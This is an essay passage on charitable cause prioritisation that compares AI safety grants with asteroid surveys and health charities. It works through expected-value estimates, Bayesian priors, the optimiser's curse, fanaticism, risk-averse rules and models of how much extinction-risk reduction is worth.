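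How this affects a donor depends on how much more long projects achieve than short ones. Suppose the same sum can fund a project lasting one, three or ten years, and that each lowers the risk of extinction only if it finishes before AI overtakes the best experts. On the fast course, suppose the chances of finishing in time are 50%, 15% and 5% respectively. The 50% is the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range, and the other two are illustrative. Kapoor and colleagues give no dates, so the slow course uses invented chances of 95%, 85% and 50%.

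| Length of project | Units of benefit if in time | Expected benefit, fast course | Expected benefit, slow course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 years | 5 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| 10 years | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The shortest project is best on the fast course and the longest on the slow one. If a donor considers the two courses equally likely, the ten-year project is the best choice, yielding 2.75 units on average, against 2.5 for the three-year project and 1.45 for the one-year project. It remains the best choice until the donor is 75% sure of the fast course. Long projects are therefore better unless the donor is fairly confident that timelines are short. This conclusion assumes that ten years of work achieves five times as much as one.

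That calculation assumes the danger is equal on both courses, which is doubtful because the fast course leaves everyone less time to prepare. If the fast course is five times as risky and each project still removes the same share of the risk, every benefit in the fast column is five times as large. If the two courses are equally likely, the three-year project now yields 4.0 units, the ten-year project 3.75 and the one-year project 3.45. The ten-year project is best only if the donor thinks the fast course has less than about a 38% chance.

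Even on the slow course, long-term funding might not go to the research AI safety organisations usually do. Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as only one of many defences. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence, and their research plans include ways to strengthen it and reform institutions.

Lifland and colleagues want the AI industry to pause and an international agreement to follow. A delay would also make longer projects more valuable. If it raised the chance of finishing a three-year project in time from 15% to 50%, the expected benefit in the fast column would rise from 0.75 to 2.5 units. A donor who expects the fast course might therefore do more for long-term science by funding work towards a slowdown than by funding the science directly.

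The fast course also gives donors a new reason to save money for later, since AI may soon be able to do safety research much more cheaply than people can. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments encourage using AI models for this work. But Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. A donor who waited to use one would have to rely on its findings about whether systems like it are safe, so research on how to check such findings has to come first.

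## Can estimates of expected return be trusted?

A donor choosing between AI safety and astronomy has to compare numbers of very different quality. Astronomers have counted asteroids, while an estimate of what an AI safety grant will achieve is mostly guesswork. A donor who funds whatever has the highest estimated return treats both numbers as equally reliable. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that this is a mistake, even if the rough estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

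In one of his examples, a passer-by could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but wildly guesses that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Anyone who took the guess literally would let the child drown. Another example compares a new restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with an older one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The website BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average score of 3.66. The same method would give the new restaurant 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

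### Combining an estimate with a prior

The ten imaginary reviews act as a prior, the estimate a person holds before seeing evidence about a particular case. For charities, Karnofsky used a normal distribution (a bell curve) both for the prior and for the error in the estimate. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation σ, and the estimate is e with an error of standard deviation s, then

adjusted value = (m/σ² + e/s²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/s²).

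A rougher estimate gets less weight. Suppose grants do 1 unit of good on average, with a standard deviation of 1. After accounting for this, an estimate of 10 units with an error of 3 becomes (1 + 10/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 1.9 units. An estimate of 1,000 units with an error of 1,000 becomes about 1.001. The donor should choose the first grant, although its original estimate is a hundred times lower.

This result depends on the shape of the prior. The normal prior gives a grant almost no chance of being worth 1,000 units, so no realistic evidence could persuade the donor that one is. A fat-tailed prior gives extreme values a small but non-negligible chance. For example, suppose one grant in 1,000 is worth 1,000 units and the rest follow the normal prior.

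| Evidence about the grant | Value with the normal prior | Value with the fat-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Estimate of 10, error 3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Estimate of 1,000, error 1,000 | 1.001 | 2.6 |
| Estimate of 1,000, error 300 | 1.011 | 205 |

The option with the higher estimate is now worth more, at 2.6 units against 1.9. Most of its value comes from the prior, though, since an unassessed grant is already worth 2.0. Better evidence makes far more difference. If a study cut the error to 300 and the estimate stayed at 1,000, the grant would be worth about 205 units to this donor, but still only about 1 to the donor with the normal prior.

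The right shape is hard to establish. *On Priors*, an essay on choosing a prior for charities, looks at published estimates for health programmes, which range from about $1 to about $10,000 per year of healthy life. This spread suggests that a few programmes are far better than the rest, but some of it may be due to error. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for aid.

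In the comments under Karnofsky's post, David Barry showed how much the assumed spread among charities matters. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved by treating a parasitic disease, and assumed that it described the top 5% of charities doing this work. If 95% of those charities fell within a tenfold range, a typical one would save a life for about $260. If they covered a ten-thousandfold range, the figure would be about $4,500.

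Carl Shulman pointed out a strange consequence of the normal prior. If humanity has a long future, then past asteroid surveys were enormously effective. Someone certain that no charity can be that effective would have to conclude, based only on an opinion about charities, that humanity has no long future. Yudkowsky made a related complaint in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. In Karnofsky's charts, the prior and the estimate hardly overlapped. Yudkowsky thought that when this happens, people should suspect that one of the two is wrong rather than just average them. Another reader replied that the charts were only meant to show how the formula works.

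Karnofsky did not want donors to rely on the formula. He thought that people usually can't write down a good prior, and that an experienced person's intuition takes in more information than any formula. Toby Ord replied that this was an objection to bad calculations of expected value, and that donors should still maximise it. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky and now runs the AI company Anthropic, saw a deeper practical problem, which was that people tend to forget the caveats once they have numbers in front of them. A commenter, Jonah S. (almost certainly Jonah Sinick), answered that the best grants may be many orders of magnitude better than the rest, and that intuition often misses differences of that size.

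For extinction risk, Sinick's point seems stronger. Intuition improves with feedback, and no donor has ever found out whether a grant prevented extinction. But the weakness of intuition doesn't make the calculations reliable. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that a person who doubts the reasoning behind an action should hesitate more, even after adjusting the probabilities for that doubt.

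Karnofsky said he had always agreed with the title of a long LessWrong reply, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. In his view, the possibility of a vast benefit neither rules out a charity nor shows that it is a good one.

### The optimiser's curse

A donor who picks the highest of several estimates should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that this happens because the option with the highest estimate is often one that was overestimated. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the EA Forum, quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has an error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 100 such options it would average about 2.5. The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler's correction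 (2007) to their figures confirmed, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate.

The curse also biases the choice towards options that are hard to assess. Suppose ten grants are all worth 1 unit. Nine of the estimates have a typical error of 0.1, and the tenth has a typical error of 2. The tenth grant ranks first nearly half the time, and when it does, its estimate averages about 2.7. A donor who compares one speculative AI project with several well-studied alternatives will therefore choose the AI project too often.

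Lowering each estimate according to its error would correct this. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, both Smith and Winkler's paper and another published a year later used a hierarchical method, in which the analyst infers the prior from the whole group of options and moves each estimate towards it. That works well for beers or hospitals, where there are many similar cases with known results, but nobody has a list of past grants against extinction and the lives each one saved. *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) criticises such remedies in charity, where finding a sound prior may be harder than the original problem. It also points out that informal judgements suffer from the curse, so a donor can't escape it by refusing to use numbers.

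If all the options have the same prior and equally rough estimates, the correction lowers the high estimates without changing their order. The optimizer's curse is then no reason to switch from one AI safety group to another. It matters when the donor compares an AI group with an asteroid survey, because one estimate is much rougher than the other.

It also makes better estimates worth paying for, as *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* argues. Suppose a donor picks the grant with the highest estimated value from 100 grants whose true values have a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the correlation between estimates and true values is 0.2, the chosen grant is on average 0.5 units better than a typical one. If research raises the correlation to 0.5, the average gain is about 1.25 units.

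### Long chains of guesses

An estimate for an AI safety grant usually multiplies several guesses. For the grant to make a difference, powerful AI must arrive, it must be dangerous without further work, research must be able to help, this particular group must do the research well, and companies must use the results. If each condition has a 50% chance, all five hold only about 3% of the time. If each guess could easily be wrong by a factor of 3, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of about 12 when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 243 when they are all in the same direction.

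Supporters of AI safety can reply that the steps aren't independent. If the first step has a 50% chance, and each later step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has a 20% chance. Research might also help in ways the chain leaves out. A critic can also make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps.

The asteroid estimates are also chains of uncertain steps, and only the frequency of impacts comes from counting. The chain is longest for a telescope used to study what ends civilisations. Astronomers have to find something and interpret it correctly, donors have to change their plans because of it, and the grants they then make have to lower the risk. Those grants might be for AI safety, which would add its own uncertain steps.

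Karnofsky put more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. With the normal prior above, one estimate of 10 with an error of 3 was worth 1.9 units. Nine such estimates, if independent, would reduce the error to 1 and raise the value to 5.5. If all nine came from people relying on the same theory and making the same mistakes, the value would stay at 1.9. XiXiDu complained about this lack of independence in 2010, saying that the arguments for SIAI supported one another.

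### Tiny probabilities of enormous benefits

Suppose a stranger demands $5 and threatens to use magic to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. The threat is almost certainly empty, but he can always name a number so large that the expected harm outweighs $5. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Critics of existential risk charities say the same reasoning makes those charities look good, because if enough people could live in the future, any chance of success seems worth funding.

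Under Karnofsky's adjustment, the stranger's bigger threats deserve less attention. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a claim of X units has an error of X, its adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 unit is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Some people instead assume a 99.99% chance that the claim is wrong, but the stranger can offset that by multiplying his number by 10,000.

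But this again depends on the normal prior, which Ord thought was wrong for such cases. The stranger gains nothing by exaggerating if the chance that a threat is real falls faster than its size grows, but if the chance falls more slowly, he can still succeed by making a bigger threat.

The journalist Dylan Matthews argued that the case for AI risk charities requires donors to tell a tiny reduction in risk from one many orders of magnitude smaller. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a post on Scott Alexander's blog, replies that people who worry about AI mostly agree that arguments from tiny probabilities are shaky, and don't depend on them or use them often. Yudkowsky had already told his colleagues to stop arguing from small probabilities of large effects. He said in his comment on Karnofsky's argument that advanced AI was very likely to have an extremely large impact, and that people could do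 something about it.

A commenter then asked what donors should do if they thought SIAI's chance of success was small. Yudkowsky answered that they should back whoever seemed most competent, since doing nothing was unacceptable. This answer is weak because the danger can be likely even if a particular grant has only a tiny chance of averting it.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, offers a better one by comparing work on existential risk to voting. A voter slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning from, say, 50%, and nobody considers that candidate's victory fantastically unlikely. Humanity's survival likewise has a substantial probability with or without the grant, which changes that probability slightly.

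Tarsney also shows that ignoring small changes in probability can lead a donor to make a series of trades that saves fewer people. Suppose a donor would always choose saving one life for certain over a one-in-1,000 chance of saving 1,001. At the start, 1,001 people will live for certain. Someone offers to save one more person whatever happens, in exchange for losing 1,001 people in one of 1,000 equally likely cases. The donor accepts, and then accepts the same offer for each of the other cases. After 1,000 trades that each looked like an improvement, 1,000 people will live for certain, one fewer than at the start.

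Capping the value of very good outcomes doesn't reliably avoid the problem. If the world is already likely to go well, saving one more life adds little to a value near the cap, while extinction would still lose nearly all of it. A donor who caps value this way might prefer a tiny reduction in extinction risk to a guaranteed benefit. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike extreme bets should accept that rationality doesn't always require a particular choice.

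*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defends accepting even the most extreme bets. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on saving one person from malaria for certain or on research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Most people would choose to save the one person, but Wilkinson doubts this intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance.

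Wilkinson's first argument starts with saving one life for certain. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better. Saving vastly more lives with a very slightly lower probability seems better still. After enough such steps, the better option is a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and anyone who rejects that conclusion has to refuse one of the trades along the way. Wilkinson admits that some people will find it easier to refuse a trade than to accept the conclusion.

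His other arguments are about the unwelcome consequences of refusing such bets. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper explains one. Suppose someone rejects extreme bets and also thinks that multiplying all the stakes by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. That person must sometimes prefer a minuscule benefit to a vast one that is only very slightly less likely. Wilkinson defends another argument against recent objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. According to this argument, people who reject such bets must sometimes let today's choice depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, even though their choice can't affect what happened there.

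These are serious arguments for taking small probabilities into account, but they don't favour AI safety over astronomy, because a telescope also has some minute chance of saving an enormous future. A donor who accepts extreme bets still has to compare one tiny probability with another, and Matthews's complaint is strongest against that comparison.

### What more cautious rules recommend

The research organisation Rethink Priorities tested alternatives to maximising expected value in a set of reports called the CURVE sequence, which *Causes and uncertainty* introduces. In the main report on risk, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy compared malaria nets, work on animal welfare and two hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk. The "conservative" project would probably lower the risk slightly. The "risky" one might lower it by more, but was less likely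 to have any effect and more likely to do harm. Duffy modelled each with benefits lasting 100 to 1,000 years and with benefits lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

She applied four cautious rules:

- Rank: order everything the donation might change from worst to best, and give extra weight to the worst.
- Size: give harmful results extra weight in proportion to how bad they are.
- Pessimism: count any expected change in risk as a benefit or harm, but give extra weight to the lowest estimates of it.
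- Avoid the worst: apply Buchak's risk-averse rule to the state of the whole world, so that preventing the worst states counts for more.

In the table, a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000, and −3 means at least 1,000 units of harm. The units differ between rules, so scores can be compared only within a column. The rank, size and avoid-the-worst columns use moderate risk aversion, and the pessimism column uses the higher of the two levels Duffy reports.

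| Project | Expected value | Rank | Size | Pessimism | Avoid the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long benefit | 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Conservative, long benefit | 4 | −3 | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter benefit | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Conservative, shorter benefit | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Campaigns against cages for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cleaner water for farmed shrimp | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
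| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hen campaigns did well under almost every rule, though that depends on Duffy's assumptions about how much hens can suffer. The existential risk projects ranged from the best option to worse than doing nothing. Even mild caution could rule them out. For example, a donor might give up a certainty of saving 10 people for a chance of saving 1,000 only if that chance were at least 3%, whereas maximizing expected value requires only 1%. Under the rank rule, this donor should reject all four existential risk projects.

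An example with the weight r(p) = p², which Buchak's method allows, shows why. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, and a grant has 1.5 chances in a million of preventing it and 0.5 in a million of causing it. With 8 billion people alive, the grant saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If the donor applies the rank rule to the grant's effects alone, the chance of causing extinction counts about double and the chance of preventing it counts for almost nothing, so the grant is worth minus 8,000 lives. If the donor applies the same weight to the world's chance of survival, which the grant raises from 90% to 90.0001%, the grant is worth about 14,400 lives.

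The two results come from the same grant and the same degree of caution. They differ because the first donor worries about personally making things worse, while the second worries about extinction. Tarsney argues that people should ultimately care about how things turn out rather than the difference they make, and that seems right when other people's lives are at stake. A donor who agrees should give little weight to the most negative scores in the rank and size columns. The pessimism column is harder to dismiss, because it reflects real uncertainty about whether a project helps at all.

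Duffy's figures illustrate how the rules behave rather than rank real charities. Many of her inputs are guesses, and she assumed small donations made at one time, with no diminishing returns. She did not model an asteroid survey or a particular AI safety organisation. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, an outside assessment, concludes that the reports do not settle whether existential risk should be the top priority. Rethink Priorities still plans to calculate expected value in its own work, and to use the rank-based and size-based approaches as extra checks.

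### How the doubts affect astronomy and AI safety

Suppose a donor thinks that spending $100 million on AI safety would lower extinction risk by one in a million, but distrusts the estimate. By Matheny's figures, the donor would have to divide the estimate by more than 400 before asteroid detection and deflection became the better choice. By Newberry's figures for finishing the asteroid search, the divisor would have to exceed 3.6 million. A normal prior could easily justify dividing by 400, but a fat-tailed prior might not.

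A donor too sceptical of rough estimates to fund AI safety would also have to discount the asteroid estimates, which rely on guesses about deflection and survival. And if only people now alive count, Matheny's asteroid programme costs over a thousand times as much per expected life saved as the best health charities. A donor who wants well-tested results would therefore fund malaria nets before telescopes. A donor would put asteroid surveys first only if they trusted rough estimates enough to choose surveys over nets, but not enough to fund AI safety. That position is possible, but only a narrow range of confidence supports it, and it also depends on how much the donor values future people.

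The rules that penalize donations for making no difference don't favor asteroid surveys either. Even the past searches were almost certainly not going to avert a disaster, however accurately astronomers could count the asteroids. Surveys do have one advantage under these rules, because they are unlikely to cause the disaster they are meant to prevent, whereas AI safety research might cause one if it also helped companies build more powerful systems.

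The case for funding telescopes that look for dead civilisations is weaker, because any doubt about the grants donors would choose after a discovery also lowers the telescopes' value. In the earlier Mars example, enough doubt about refuges would make the search worthless.

Jonah S. returned to the discussion of Karnofsky's post in January 2012. He thought it was hugely uncertain what present efforts could achieve against future technologies. He also thought advanced technologies were at least a thousand times as likely to cause human extinction as the risks people already understood well. If Jonah S. was Sinick, his view had changed a lot since 2010, when he preferred to fund work on asteroids. He did not recommend giving to AI safety, but wanted to build a community of careful donors who could change their plans as the evidence improved. The most useful evidence for such donors would be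 about whether safety research works, because they trust that estimate least and it is the one most likely to change where they give.

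## How much is a small cut in extinction risk worth?

A donor who knew exactly how much a grant would lower the chance of extinction would still have to decide what that was worth. Suppose again that $100 million lowers it by one in a million. If only people alive today count, the grant saves a life for every $12,500, while the best health charities save one for about $3,500. The grant can still be the better choice if future people count too, but then its value depends on how many of them there are likely to be.

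### Safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled space. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second settlement was delayed.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety first, even though this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. His reason was that galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity had a billion years to use them, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that time. An extra percentage point of existential risk would also lose 1% in expectation. He therefore judged a one-point cut in the risk to be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

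The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Extra happy lives make the world better, and each counts as much as the last, however many there are.
- Future lives will be worth living.
- A life in the distant future matters as much as one today.
- If humanity survives the present dangers, it will probably last long enough to settle space.

Bostrom defended the first three and thought the conclusion would survive some weakening of the first and third. He did not defend the last one separately. He also considered the view that only people who exist already or will exist anyway matter. On that view, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of the 6 billion lives then in progress, a loss he thought comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease.

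### A dangerous future is worth less

The philosopher David Thorstad grants the moral assumptions and attacks the last one in *High risk, low reward* (2023). His starting point is a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence is worth v if humanity survives it, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

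v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4v. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that a grant cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, or v/r altogether. The grant is worth

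f × r × v/r = f·v.

Removing a tenth of the risk is worth 0.1v whether the risk started at 20% or 0.2%. A higher risk gives the grant more to remove but leaves less future to protect, and the two effects cancel out. If the grant instead removes a fixed amount of risk, such as one in a million, it is worth less when the background risk is high.

Settling space doesn't change this result much if the danger persists. Thorstad assumes that the value of a century grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread out from Earth in every direction. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is then worth about 60v, compared with 75 million v if the risk is 0.2%. At 20% per century, humanity has about a one in 5 billion chance of lasting 100 centuries, so settling Bostrom's supercluster adds little to the expected value.

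### If the danger passes

The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v/0.001, or 1,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, so it is worth 20v instead of 0.1v.

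The value of a cut in extinction risk depends on both how long the dangerous period lasts and how high the risk is afterwards. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show the value of the same one-tenth cut.

| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

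Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying each day. One faces this risk for a weekend and should spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad thinks the evidence for a short dangerous period is weak, but a donor who maximises expected value doesn't have to think such a period is likely. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and otherwise it stays at 20%, the one-tenth cut is worth about 2.1v, or 21 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. His reply is therefore strongest against donors who are nearly sure that the risk will stay high, or who distrust small probabilities of large benefits.

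To turn v into lives, suppose 8 billion people are alive at any time and each lives 80 years. A century then contains 10 billion lives. The next table gives the cost per life, using the assumed one-in-a-million cut for AI safety and Matheny's figures for asteroid detection and deflection.

| Who counts | AI safety | Asteroid defence |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | $12,500 | $5 million |
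| Future people too, if the risk stays at 20% | $2,000 | $800,000 |
| Future people too, if it falls to 0.1% after this century | $10 | $4,000 |

AI safety stays 400 times cheaper in every row because both grants protect the same future.

### Whether AI could end the danger

Thorstad examines several reasons to expect a safer future. One is that people will settle other planets, but this mainly protects them against natural disasters. Ord put the natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century, out of a total risk of one in six. Another is that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that safety technology can be dangerous too and that, for example, a tool that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

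He sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger, because it raises too many other questions for one paper. But AI may be the strongest reason to expect the danger to end. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that an aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes institutions enforced by advanced AI, which might last for an extremely long time. Something like this seems necessary, because the 20v result requires the risk to fall by a factor of 200 and stay that low for about a thousand centuries.

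An AI that does what its owner wants could make a long, secure future possible, but would not guarantee it. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including the power to make new weapons more easily. He also thinks much alignment work brings that power closer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) likewise list highly destructive technologies and concentrated power as challenges separate from an AI takeover.

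If AI does bring the fall in risk, the comparison with asteroids changes a little. Suppose the 20% risk this century comes entirely from AI, and safe AI reduces all later risk to 0.1% a century. Preventing an AI catastrophe leads to a future worth 1,000v. Preventing an asteroid impact before AI arrives leads to a world that still has to survive AI, so that future is worth 80% as much, or 800v. Per unit of risk removed, AI safety is therefore worth only a quarter more than asteroid defence.

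Timing makes a larger difference. A safe superintelligence could presumably find and deflect asteroids itself. If it arrives in ten years, only about a tenth of this century's impact risk comes before then, and a telescope bought today is worth a tenth as much as it would be otherwise. NEO Surveyor is not due to reach its 90% target until around 2040.

The same model gives a reason to look beyond surviving the arrival of AI. If the risk in each later century were 0.1% instead of 0.2%, the expected value of the future would rise from 400v to 800v. That gain is 20 times the gain from cutting this century's risk by one-tenth. Nobody knows how to reduce later risk that much, but work on how people would govern a world with advanced AI could be worth funding even if it did little to prevent a takeover.

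### A future that may be bad

So far every future life has counted as good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) challenges this assumption on the grounds that forecasts in most fields become unreliable within decades, while calculations of the future's value assume good lives for 100 million years or more. If people know nothing about whether the distant future will be good, they should consider a good future and an equally bad one equally likely, so the two cancel out. A cut in extinction risk is then worth only the present lives it saves, which brings the AI grant back to $12,500 per life.

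Complete ignorance is a strong assumption, since most people try to avoid suffering and will probably go on trying. If a good future is even slightly more likely than an equally bad one, preventing extinction is worth something on average. With a 55% chance of the good future and a 45% chance of the bad one, the net value is a tenth of what it would be if a good future were certain. In the most favourable row of the table, this raises the cost per life from $10 to about $100. If the probabilities were reversed, preventing extinction would on average do more harm than good.

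This objection applies equally to asteroid defence and AI safety, except that the AI may survive a catastrophe it causes, while an asteroid would leave nobody behind. A forum post, *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, guesses that if advanced AI led to human extinction, it would very probably leave suitable successors, either AIs or combinations of AIs and humans. Someone who agrees should value a cut in AI risk less than an equal cut in asteroid risk, while someone who expects the AI to create vast suffering should value it more.

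The institutions that might keep humanity safe could also make a bad future permanent. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. If he is right, donors who care about the distant future should also compare safety work with efforts to prevent a few people from seizing lasting control.

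### Comparison with lives saved today

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) also argues that common estimates exaggerate the advantage of reducing extinction risk over funding health charities. The paper re-examines a proposal to spend $250 billion on biosecurity to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie originally put the cost at about 13 cents to $1,600 per year of life, depending on how they estimated the danger. They assumed that the programme would lower biological risk in every future century and that nothing else would cause extinction. Thorstad instead assumes a total extinction risk of 20% per century and a benefit only in this century. This raises the cost to between $250 and $3.1 million per year of life, compared with about $100 for the best health charities.

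He also questions the number of future people. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if current trends continue. With 30 billion future people and the 8 billion now alive, a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk saves at most 38,000 lives, or one for every $2,600. That is only slightly better than the best health charities, however safe later centuries become. But nobody has good evidence about birth rates a thousand years from now, and the projection leaves out digital minds, which might reproduce quite differently.

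Health charities may also do good beyond the lives they save. Thorstad notes that they contribute to economic growth, which the $100 figure omits. The same doubts about long-term effects apply here, so it would be unfair to count long-term benefits for only one side.

The forum post makes the more general objection that averting extinction mostly raises the chance of worlds that are only slightly better, such as one where the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. This is true if the same threat soon returns. It is much less convincing for an asteroid, since a world that avoids a rare impact should have about the same prospects as any other world. For AI, the objection's strength depends on whether the first system people manage to control makes the next one safer.

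Donors who count only existing people might still strongly favour AI safety if AI could greatly extend their lives. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom supposes that successful superintelligence would raise people's average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. On that assumption, the one-in-a-million cut in AI risk costs about $9 per year of life, instead of $312. But delaying superintelligence would also lose more years of life. Bostrom calculates that launching it immediately would raise life expectancy, compared with never building it, unless the chance that it killed everyone exceeded 97%. If people gained only 20 more years, that limit would fall to 33%. Donors who count only existing people should therefore prefer safety research that doesn't slow AI down much. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that this way of counting is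 correct.

### What a society should spend

A government can justify spending on extinction risk without counting future generations. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the coronavirus pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a death rate of around 0.3%. Jones, an economist, then models a selfish person who can give up some consumption now for a better chance of staying alive. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

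s/(1 − s) = η × δ × L.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the remaining risk, and L is the value of the person's remaining life divided by their annual consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so L is about 180. With η = 0.01 and δ = 1%, the person should spend about 1.8% of income.

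For the full model, Jones's main assumptions are:

- Without any spending, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- A full year's GDP would remove half of the part that can be removed.

Jones calculates that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was too small or money did too little to reduce it.

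These results look too high by Jones's own figures. Ten years of spending at 15.8% adds up to about $134,000 per person, but cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to count ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. If the cost is counted in all ten years, the best amount to spend under the same assumptions is zero.

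Large public spending can still be justified after this correction if the risk is higher or if we give some weight to future people. With the corrected cost, a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even a 1% risk justifies spending about 5% of GDP if we also count the lives of one future generation as large as the present one. All of these figures depend on the guess about how much spending reduces the risk.

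In an interview with Stanford's business school, Jones says the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). He describes the companies' race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each continues because the others will, and suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Only a government could impose such a tax, and a donor's $100 million would add little to that total.

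Unlike a donor, a government asks whether its citizens value the added safety more than the consumption they give up to fund it. If the United States paid $100 million for a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk and counted only its roughly 340 million people, it would save 340 expected lives at about $294,000 each, far below the $10 million it is willing to pay to save a life. Matheny's asteroid programme would cost about $118 million per expected American life saved, so the cut in extinction risk alone would not justify it, although protection against smaller impacts might.

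A donor has already decided to give the money away, so the alternative is another charity. The donor's $100 million would have to lower extinction risk by about 3.6 in a million to match the best health charities, without counting future people or any extra years that AI might add to existing lives.

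## Do AI safety organisations turn money into safety?

Money given to AI safety lowers the chance of extinction only if some organisation does something useful with it. A donor can be right that AI is the greatest danger and still find no group worth funding. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a review of the charity that is now MIRI, Karnofsky (2012) warned against funding an organisation just because it is the only one working on a cause the donor cares about.

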